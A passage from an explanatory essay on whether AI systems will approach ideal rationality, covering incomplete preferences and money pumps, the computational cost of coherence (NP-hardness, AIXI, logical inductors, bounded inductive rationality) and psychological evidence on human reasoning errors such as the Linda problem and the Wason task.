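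Grace expects such a change to leave most of the agent's preferences recognisable. An agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on twelve than develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less, and so pursue whatever it wants more effectively. She calls this a guess, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also applies only to an agent that has something like preferences, can notice when they conflict and is able to change. For a program with only habits, any pressure to become coherent has to come from its builders or from competition.

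Training can create pressure against inconsistency. If developers score a delivery planner by when the last parcel arrives, a planner that drives in circles gets a low score, even if an observer could easily invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. But any prediction about how the planner will behave then depends on what the developers reward. If they also penalise illegal turns, the planner may learn to weigh its actions as well as the arrival time, and it can then reject an illegal shortcut without being inconsistent.

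Bales similarly concludes that researchers cannot predict anything from the claim that a system maximises expected utility until they narrow down its possible utility functions, perhaps by studying current training methods or by arguing that simple functions are more likely. He suggests that this knowledge of the system's goals may then be more informative than the mathematical model itself.

### Options that an agent leaves unranked

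Money pumps seem more convincing against circular preferences than against an agent that violates completeness by not ranking some of its options. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooked this condition, and that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book all assume it. Much of the case for expected utility therefore depends on completeness.

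An unranked pair is different from a tie. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first as soon as it contains $11. But suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. Adding a dollar to the egg might not make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she isn't indifferent but has what Thornley calls a "preferential gap". Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, consider such gaps ubiquitous in ordinary life and want to revise decision theory so that it can advise people who have them.

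Gaps in preferences can lead to a loss. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar, and someone offers her the album for both. She has no preference, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again she has no preference, and if she accepts, she is back to having the egg but has lost the dollar.

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. When the second offer comes, she recalls that she gave up the egg with a dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone, so she refuses and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step.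 An agent that follows the rule is immune to every money pump for completeness, yet no utility function can represent its preferences.

The program does need to remember what it has refused, but this seems a small burden for a computer, and forgetting an old refusal would usually lose it only a little. Bales nevertheless suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, not to describe how it makes decisions.

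In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell reject the idea that gaps in an agent's preferences are harmless. Wentworth had once defended an agent with such a gap, which would trade neither anchovy pizza for mushroom nor mushroom for anchovy. He later decided that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect and better in none.

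This could happen in a planning committee where one member cares only about speed, another cares only about cost, and each has a veto. Suppose that on half of all mornings, someone proposes a change that gives the first member 10 points and takes 1 point from the second. On the other mornings, the figures are reversed. If each member vetoes every change that hurts them, no proposal passes. If they agree in advance to accept every proposal, each gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points a morning. Both members would prefer this agreement, but it makes the committee behave as if it could rank speed against cost.

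Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), replies that an agent can avoid such losses and keep many of its preference gaps. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends Thornley's idea from single options to whole plans. From the plans it currently finds acceptable, the agent picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule and reasoning backwards from the possible endings will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The committee could therefore choose to accept every proposal, since both members prefer that plan to refusing everything. It would not have to rank every plan that favours speed against every plan that favours cost.

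Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually fills in all the gaps. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Gaps can close when an agent discovers options it had never considered, but Petersen proves that under certain conditions some will always remain. Suppose the agent's options are eggs and albums, each with various sums of money, and it can rank eggs against eggs and albums against albums, but no egg against any album. However many choices it faces, there will still be at least two options it may choose between arbitrarily.

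One commenter objected that the agent still picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This is a serious objection for people who want to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to make it accept being shut down. It matters less for exploitation, because an agent following Petersen's rule can avoid sure losses whether or not an observer can predict its later behaviour.

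Gaps in an agent's preferences also create difficulties when it doesn't know what it will get. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone tapes a dollar to the left box. The left box seems clearly better, since it offers the same chances as the right one with a dollar added to each prize. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the woman does not prefer the left box's prize and the dollar to the right box's prize. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires her to prefer the left box.

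Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds another conflict. It seems reasonable to prefer one lottery to another only if at least one of its prizes is better than at least one of the other's, but this principle conflicts with the independence condition when an agent has gaps in its preferences across a rich enough range of options. Such agents therefore have to give up some attractive principle, though this alone does not show that they lose anything.

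### Partway to coherence

No real agent can make all its beliefs coherent, but it can get closer. Julia Staffel, a philosopher who wrote *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) about degrees of rationality, has studied when this helps, partly with Glauber De Bona. One can measure how incoherent a set of credences is by its distance from the nearest coherent set. On suitable measures, moving the credences straight towards that set reduces the sure loss and makes them more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be.

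The coherent pair nearest to the forecaster's credences of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.55 and 0.45. The accuracy score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better.

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Sure loss per unit staked | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
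| 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Moving halfway to the nearest coherent pair improves both scores, and moving all the way improves them a little more. The pair in the last row is also coherent, but it is less accurate than the pair she started with if the claim is false. So whether becoming coherent is sure to improve accuracy depends on which coherent pair the forecaster moves to.

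The guaranteed gain is also very small. Suppose the claim is true and an hour of research moves her credences to 0.9 and 0.3. They now add up to 1.2, so she is more incoherent than before and would lose 0.20 per unit to a bookmaker. But her score falls from 0.41 to 0.10, a far bigger improvement than coherence alone could give her. A system with an hour to spare should therefore often spend it learning more about the world instead of making its credences coherent.

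Removing one inconsistency can also create another. Suppose exactly one of three routes is fastest, and a dispatcher gives the north road a 50% chance of being it, the harbour road 50% and the tunnel 20%. She gives "north or harbour" 80%, which fits her figure for the tunnel but not her figures for the two roads. If she raises it to 100% to match the roads, it no longer fits the tunnel. A bookmaker could then sell her a ticket on "north or harbour" and another on the tunnel for 1.20 in total, exactly one of which will pay 1. Before the change, she would have paid 1.00 for the pair and broken even.

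When an agent can't meet one condition for the best result, meeting the others may make things worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best. The planning program that allowed too little time for traffic and too much for unloading had this problem, since correcting only one error would have made its predicted arrival times less accurate. To avoid this, engineers would have to know about both errors, or test whether each repair improves the program's predictions before keeping it.

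## Whether the ideal can be approximated at an affordable price

Both camps accept that finding and testing repairs takes computing power, and that removing every fault would take more than any machine could supply. They disagree about whether a system could approximate the ideal cheaply. A system that could get very close for a few cents' worth of computing would behave almost as the ideal agent does.

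### The price of exact calculation

Omohundro estimates that choosing the ideal action in the most direct way takes $N S^N A^N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of moments, $S$ is the number of possible sensations and $A$ is the number of possible actions. The calculation pairs every sequence of sensations with every sequence of actions, so with ten possible sensations and ten possible actions, each additional moment multiplies the number of pairs by 100. Twenty moments take 20 × 10<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> steps, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about six million billion years to finish them.

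The direct method is often inefficient, however. Suppose that what the agent senses next depends only on what it senses now and what it does, and that its utility is the sum of a reward at each moment. It can then start with the last moment, find the best action for each of the ten sensations, and work backwards, reusing the values it has already found. Each moment takes 10 × 10 × 10 steps (every sensation, every action, every possible next sensation), so 20 moments take 20,000. The answer is still exactly optimal. The reduction in steps is entirely due to the distant past not mattering in this world.

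### Checking beliefs for contradictions

Cherniak held that agents must draw some, but not all, of the consequences of their beliefs, and he supported this view in a 1986 book with a calculation about consistency. A truth table tests a set of beliefs by listing every combination of true and false. Two independent beliefs need four lines, three need eight, and $n$ need $2^n$. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe, it would not finish the table for 138 independent beliefs.

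Making the machine a million times faster would raise the limit by only 20 beliefs, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. A quantum computer would help more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a quantum algorithm that searches an unsorted list in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. At the same speed per step, that would raise the limit to about 275 beliefs, which is still far fewer than anyone has.

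Truth tables are crude, but computer scientists doubt that any method is fast for every set of beliefs. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Checking consistency is the standard example of an "NP-complete" problem. If someone gives you a combination of true and false that fits all your beliefs, you can quickly confirm that it does, but finding one seems much harder. A fast method for checking consistency would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including the puzzle of dividing couriers into willing trios. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

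The problem gets worse in richer languages. Checking beliefs about what several other people know appears to be harder still. For first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some", no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Even in the simplest logic, a logically omniscient agent would know every logical truth, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some with fewer than 100 basic statements probably have no proof of feasible length in the usual systems.

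The length of a proof also depends on the method of reasoning. If you put 21 parcels into 20 lockers, at least one locker will hold at least two parcels. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that proofs of this kind of statement grow exponentially with the number of lockers if they use resolution, a technique found in many automated theorem provers. Samuel Buss then showed that ordinary textbook systems can prove the same statements in proofs of manageable length.

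A designer can also limit the kinds of beliefs the system holds. If every belief is a simple rule, such as "if the depot is open and the van is loaded, the round can begin", a program can check even a large set quickly. But such a system can't record that either the north road or the tunnel has closed unless it also records which one.

### Estimating probabilities

Calculating probabilities is similarly hard. AI researchers often store them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events directly influence which others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. To see why, suppose a network gives each basic statement an independent 50% chance of being true. The probability that all of someone's beliefs are true is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so a fast way to calculate that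 probability would also be a fast way to check consistency.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even finding an approximate answer is hard in general. Suppose the beliefs are built from 20 basic statements. If the beliefs are consistent, the probability that they all come out true is at least one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Now suppose you learn that either they all came out true or an unrelated event with a probability of one in a billion happened. The probability that the beliefs all came out true is now at least 99.8% if they are consistent and zero if they are not. You could therefore check consistency with an estimate that might be wrong by 40 percentage points, so getting that estimate must be as hard as checking consistency.

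This example depends on learning something that was extremely unlikely beforehand. With ordinary evidence, a program can often get a good estimate by simulation. Suppose a van is late and the dispatcher wants to know how likely it is that the bridge is closed. The program simulates many mornings, keeps those on which the van is late, and counts how often the bridge was closed. With 1,000 such mornings, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points. Getting that many takes about 10,000 simulated mornings if the van is late one morning in ten, and about a billion if it is late one morning in a million. Better sampling methods can reduce these numbers a great deal, though probably not in every network.

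A system could therefore come close to ideal probabilities in familiar situations with little computation and still be far off after a very surprising event, when good judgement may matter most.

### Better methods and typical cases

The delivery planner's problem is also hard in the worst case. Suppose a van has to leave its depot, visit 19 other places and return. If each trip takes the same time in both directions, there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, different routes. A computer that tried a billion routes a second would need almost two years to try them all.

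Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman applied to this problem in 1962, avoids most of that work. Suppose the van has visited the school and the bakery and is now at the bank. The order of the first two stops doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so the program keeps only the quicker order. Doing this for every set of places and every current position takes about 20<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>20</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>8</sup>, steps. At a billion steps a second, the program finds the best route in less than half a second. On a small computer in the van, running 100 million steps a second, it would take about four seconds, which is twice as long as the delivery planner has.

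The number of steps still grows exponentially, as the table shows. At a billion steps a second, a trillion steps take about 17 minutes, and a thousand trillion take between 11 and 12 days.

| Calculation | Number of steps | Largest problem within a trillion steps | Largest problem within a thousand trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal action, computed directly | $N \times 100^N$ | 5 moments | 7 moments |
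| Consistency by truth table | $2^n$ | 39 beliefs | 49 beliefs |
| Best route by trying them all | $(n-1)!/2$ | 16 places | 18 places |
| Best route by dynamic programming | $n^2 \times 2^n$ | 30 places | 39 places |
| Comparing every pair in a list | $n^2$ | 1 million items | 31 million items |

Large route problems are easier to solve if we give up the guarantee of a fast answer in every case, or accept a route that is slightly too long. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reports that researchers have solved problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. They can measure this without knowing the shortest tour by calculating a length that no tour could beat. An error of that size would add about six seconds to a 214-minute delivery round.

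Programs that check logical consistency also do far better in practice than the worst case suggests. Engineers routinely use them for computer security and for verifying proofs, and the programs solve some planning problems with millions of variables. Cherniak's limit of 138 beliefs therefore applies to checking with truth tables, and is a poor guide to how many beliefs a good program could check.

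Worst cases matter more when someone is looking for them. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, is normally very fast, but an attacker can send it lists that slow it down badly. Cryptographers choose problems that they expect to be hard for everyone. An AI system with rivals would face more of these hard cases than one that plans deliveries.

### Whether small advantages matter

Some writers have concluded from complexity theory that advanced AI will not be very powerful. Branwen reconstructs their argument roughly as follows. Most important tasks are in hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its competitors. This brings it only slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term effects. The technology writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence,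 doubling the designer's ability multiplies the new mind's intelligence by only about 1.4. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Branwen thinks the argument depends on all its premises and that most are doubtful. An agent can use randomness, accept approximate answers, or specialise in the cases it meets. It can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines painted on the floor, and spies who can't break a code can steal the key. Two agents that face the same exponential growth may also differ enormously in speed and hardware. He adds that small advantages on single tasks can greatly affect what an agent achieves, that these effects can compound, and that people could run many copies of a successful system.

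A small advantage could compound. For example, if one trading program earned 0.1% more per day than another and reinvested everything, it would have about 28% more money after 250 trading days and about 12 times as much after ten years. This would hold only if its trades didn't change prices and its rival didn't copy it.

Branwen makes a strong case against the claim that complexity will keep AI weak. His argument gives less support to the claim that AI will become ideally rational, because most of his ways around hard problems give up part of the ideal. A spy who steals a key, for example, can read the message without being any better at mathematics.

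The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Branwen, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern fully general methods on ever larger problems. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* disagreed, arguing that if a problem is in a hard class, that is decent evidence that it is hard in practice, especially if the result covers approximate answers to average cases. The commenter's position seems better. The world tour shows how little computation a near-perfect answer can take, but Dagum and Luby's theorem is a reason not to expect this for every problem.

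### AIXI and its computable relatives

Theorists have also tried to define good reasoning independently of any particular problem. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It maximises expected reward, using probabilities from Solomonoff induction. Each program that simulates a possible environment starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world.

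No computer can run AIXI, because no method can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter therefore described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only decision programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an estimate of its future reward. Among the programs it can prove never overestimate, AIXI*tl* follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps per decision. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

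In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a much more practical agent based on AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple prediction models, and sampled possible futures instead of considering them all. Their agent learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified version of Pac-Man from experience. But it approximates an agent that considers only those simple models, so its success is only weak evidence of how closely a real machine could approach AIXI in a complicated world.

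Russell and Subramanian also suspected that simple designs that are correct but far too slow may be poor starting points for finding the best program a machine can run. If so, AIXI may be more useful as a definition of ideal rationality than as a guide to building AI.

### A market for mathematical claims

AIXI can be uncertain about its surroundings, but it has unlimited computation for mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a theory of how a limited reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. They called a reasoner that meets their standard a logical inductor.

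Each day, the reasoner gives every claim a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the claim's probability. A ticket on the claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Efficient programs called traders buy and sell tickets at these prices, while a separate process slowly proves more theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

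Suppose the reasoner always prices a ticket at 0.20 if it pays 1 when a particular remote digit of π is 7, and a new digit is chosen each day. If these digits are as irregular as they look, about one in ten will be a 7. A trader that sells the reasoner one ticket a day then gains about 0.10 a day on average, and its total profit grows without limit. To meet the standard, the reasoner must lower its prices towards 0.10 before anyone has calculated the digits. It can therefore assign sensible probabilities without logical omniscience.

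Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices settle over time into coherent probabilities, but the prices on any particular day may be incoherent. The standard also allows a mistake that the reasoner makes only a thousand times, if traders can make only limited profits from it. The researchers' algorithm could run on an ordinary computer in principle, but it finds prices by brute-force search and is far too slow to use.

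*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that the theory gave no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task. Logical induction thus supports convergence in the limit, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a reasoner would improve with another year of computing.

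### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

Probabilities alone do not determine what an agent should do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a standard for agents that make a series of decisions and learn from the rewards. They wanted to avoid assuming logical omniscience, partly because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure payment of ½ and a box that contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the payment and 0 if it chooses the box. No agent could both know its choice in advance and always make the best one. If it knew it would take the payment, the box would be better, and if it knew it would take the box, the payment would be better.

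Their agent makes a choice and estimates its reward each time. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. The standard has two parts. The agent must not keep overestimating its rewards, so the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

must end up at or below zero as the number of decisions $T$ grows, where $e_t$ is the agent's estimate for decision $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward it receives, between 0 and 1. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its recommendations and find that the rewards fall further and further short of the promises in total.

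Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure amount, which varies, and a ticket that pays 1 or 0 according to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that. Because this promise always holds, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the sure amount. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn these amounts. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499 and so on, it must learn, nearly every time, to take the ticket when the sure amount is below 0.5 and the sure amount when it is above.

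Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids for the right to make the decision, up to the balance of its account. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that lost its money through bad luck is eventually tested again.

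This agent needs only slightly more computation per decision than the hypotheses it considers. If each hypothesis takes on the order of $g(t)$ steps at decision $t$, the agent can take on the order of $g(t)q(t)$ steps, where $q$ grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, an agent that covers every such hypothesis can't avoid an extra factor of this kind.

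The number of decisions the agent needs may be the larger obstacle. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ at decision $n$. Suppose hypothesis number 1,000 starts with nothing and its best rival always bids 0.3. Hypothesis 1,000 has to accumulate 0.3 before its first test, which would take a number of decisions with more than 130,000 digits. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ also meets the paper's conditions and cuts the wait to about 22 billion decisions, or less than nine months at a thousand decisions a second, but the agent would overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

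The guarantees therefore hold only in the limit, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also states that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours on a given computer for every possible problem. A standard that applies only in the limit is much easier to meet than bounded optimality, but an agent can meet it and still perform badly for a very long time.

Meeting the standard also leaves much of an agent's behaviour open. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents that meet it may learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents may also settle into many other patterns. They learn to avoid sure losses in the limit, but it is an open question whether a stronger version of the standard would make their estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.

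A developer could shorten the wait by putting the most promising hypotheses first, since the first receives a million times the allowance of the thousandth. To choose that order, the developer would have to know something about the problem beforehand, just as using dynamic programming requires knowing that the order of earlier stops doesn't matter.

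## How far human reasoning falls short of the ideal

People also reason with limited computation, and they have been studied for longer than any other general reasoner. Abram Demski argued for caution about AI partly on the grounds that the intelligent things we know of in nature are comparatively rational. Psychologists disagree about how rational people are. Some have collected seemingly elementary mistakes that educated people keep making, while others have found tasks on which people do almost as well as is mathematically possible.

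### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she worried about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. A driver who thinks a closed bridge and heavy traffic are more likely than a closed bridge makes the same mistake.

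Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the match even though it makes the statement less probable. When people ranked eight statements about her, the average ranks for probability and resemblance correlated at 0.98.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Doctors made similar mistakes in their own field. Most judged that a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was more likely to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath than to have partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients. The error rate averaged 91% over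 five such problems. Of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

Later researchers have also found the error, but often at much lower rates. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the problem to students in California, paid some of them $4 for a correct answer, and let some discuss it in groups before answering individually. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) asked British psychology students to rate the statements from 0 to 100.

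| Study | Participants and task | Share who erred |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 142 undergraduates, choosing the more probable statement | 85% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 60 undergraduates, choosing which statement to bet on | 56% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |
| Charness and colleagues | 86 students alone, no reward for a correct answer | 58% |
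| Charness and colleagues | 94 students alone, with the reward | 33% |
| Charness and colleagues | 48 students in groups of three, with the reward | 10% |
| Marshall and Meins | 82 students, rating each statement | 37% |

Many people can therefore avoid the error if they have an incentive to think or someone to talk to. Charness and colleagues conclude that economists needn't worry about it. That conclusion seems premature, since people make many decisions alone, and expertise did not protect the doctors from the error. Discussion also helped less than it could have. If one person who saw the answer had always convinced the other two, the paid groups of three would have erred only about 4% of the time.

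People also make this mistake in problems that don't involve Linda. Marshall and Meins described a player who wins by drawing a green poker chip from a bag of 30 green and 90 yellow. The opposing team has two players, one with an identical bag and one with 90 green chips and 30 yellow, and both must draw green to win. The single player's chance is 25% and the team's is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, but 60% of the students thought the team had the better chance. The problem had no personality description to mislead them, and its wording was hard to misread. On three other versions, with the chips divided differently, between 20% and 31% made the error.

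Some psychologists think people make the conjunction error because they are asked about the probability of a single case, and that they do better when they count. Ralph Hertwig, who held this view, and Kahneman, who did not, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description, with mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. On average, those asked about bank tellers said 10 in 100, and those asked about feminist bank tellers said 19. The error disappeared for a second character, a rebellious college dropout called James. People expected 18 in 100 to be Republicans and 15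 to be both Republicans and artists. Each participant answered only one version of each question, so the experiment shows that groups gave inconsistent answers, but not that any individual did.

### Cards and medical tests

Peter Wason's selection task tests logic instead of probability. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The correct choice is the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People often pick the 3 instead of the 7, though nothing behind the 3 could break the rule.

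*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Among people who made one of the four selections that researchers usually report, 19% were right when the rule was abstract, 29% when it concerned everyday matters such as how someone travels to a city, and 64% when it limited what people may do, such as by setting a minimum age for drinking beer. The logic is the same each time, so people who fail with letters and numbers can often reason correctly in another setting. They can also improve with practice. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that people who got feedback over repeated trials switched to looking for cards that could break the rule.

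In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual choice would be sensible outside the laboratory. To find out whether a rare mushroom makes people ill, you would question people who ate it and people who are ill, but not the millions of healthy people, because hardly any of them ate it. This may well explain where the habit comes from, but the 3 is still not a useful card when the rule applies only to the four cards in the task.

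Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. *So You Think You’re a Bayesian?*, a forum post, describes a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If the test also detects every real case, there will be about 50 false alarms and one true one among 1,000 people, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. In one replication only 12% of participants worked this out.

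People also do better at Bayesian problems when they get counts instead of probabilities. In a widely used version, set out in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, 10 of 1,000 people are ill. Eight of the 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 who are healthy. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8%, which you can work out without multiplying any percentages. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a review in which 4% of people solved such problems when they got probabilities and 24% when they got counts, so about three quarters still failed with counts. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found in a study of 342 students that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

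A shortage of general ability does not seem to explain all such errors. Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared American students' errors with their scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, and reported in 2008 that many classic errors were unrelated to ability. These included base-rate neglect, and the Linda error when each student judged only one of the two statements. Students with higher scores did do better on the selection task. Students at one university differ less in ability than people in general, which may hide some of the connection. Stanovich and West argue that ability helps once something in the problem prompts a person to distrust their first answer, and that many problems contain no such prompt. An AI system could similarly be able to apply Bayes' rule but fail to recognise when to use it.

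### Tasks on which people do well

The evidence for a small gap comes largely from tasks that resemble everyday life. In *Optimal predictions in everyday cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict totals from partial information, such as a man's life span from his current age or a film's total earnings from what it had earned so far. The best method depends on the quantity. A man of 18 and a man of 39 will probably die at about the same age, so their predicted life spans should be close. Film earnings vary so widely that a good prediction is roughly a multiple of the earnings so far. People's typical answers followed the right pattern in each case and were usually close to the best prediction from the real statistics.

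Those typical answers, however, combined many people's predictions. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, showed that the group could be accurate even if each person remembered only two relevant examples. Someone who remembered only one man dying at 60 and another at 92 would predict poorly, but her errors and other people's would tend to cancel out. The spread of the answers fitted this explanation better than the idea that everyone knows the true statistics. If this explanation is right, the original study shows that crowds predict well but is much weaker evidence that individuals do.

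Studies of the senses give stronger evidence about individuals. Suppose you judge the height of a ridge by looking at it and touching it, and each sense gives a reading with some random error. If neither sense is biased and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s_v/\sigma_v^2 + s_t/\sigma_t^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

where $s_v$ and $s_t$ are the readings from vision and touch, and $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are their variances. If vision gives 55 mm with a variance of 1 and touch gives 50 mm with a variance of 4, the best estimate is 54 mm. Its variance is 0.8, which is better than vision alone. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tried this in 2002, measuring the reliability of each sense separately and then adding noise to what people saw. As vision got worse, people relied more on touch, by close to the amount the formula gives.

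In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed a large body of research in which perception was not optimal, and described eight classes of suboptimal decision. For instance, people trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and in some experiments give the wrong weight to one of two senses. Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop arguing over whether perception is optimal and build detailed models of what observers do. Their review makes it hard to treat the ridge experiment as typical. Even in that experiment, people made nearly the best use of noisy readings, but a better eye would have given them more accurate ones.

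Claims that the mind is Bayesian are also easy to overstate. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) describe Bayesian modeling as a way of generating hypotheses, not as a claim that people are optimal. Marcus and Davis (2013) object that its supporters can often choose the task and adjust the model until the two agree.

### Stopping near the anchor

Accepting some errors may be reasonable if it saves effort. In an experiment from the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

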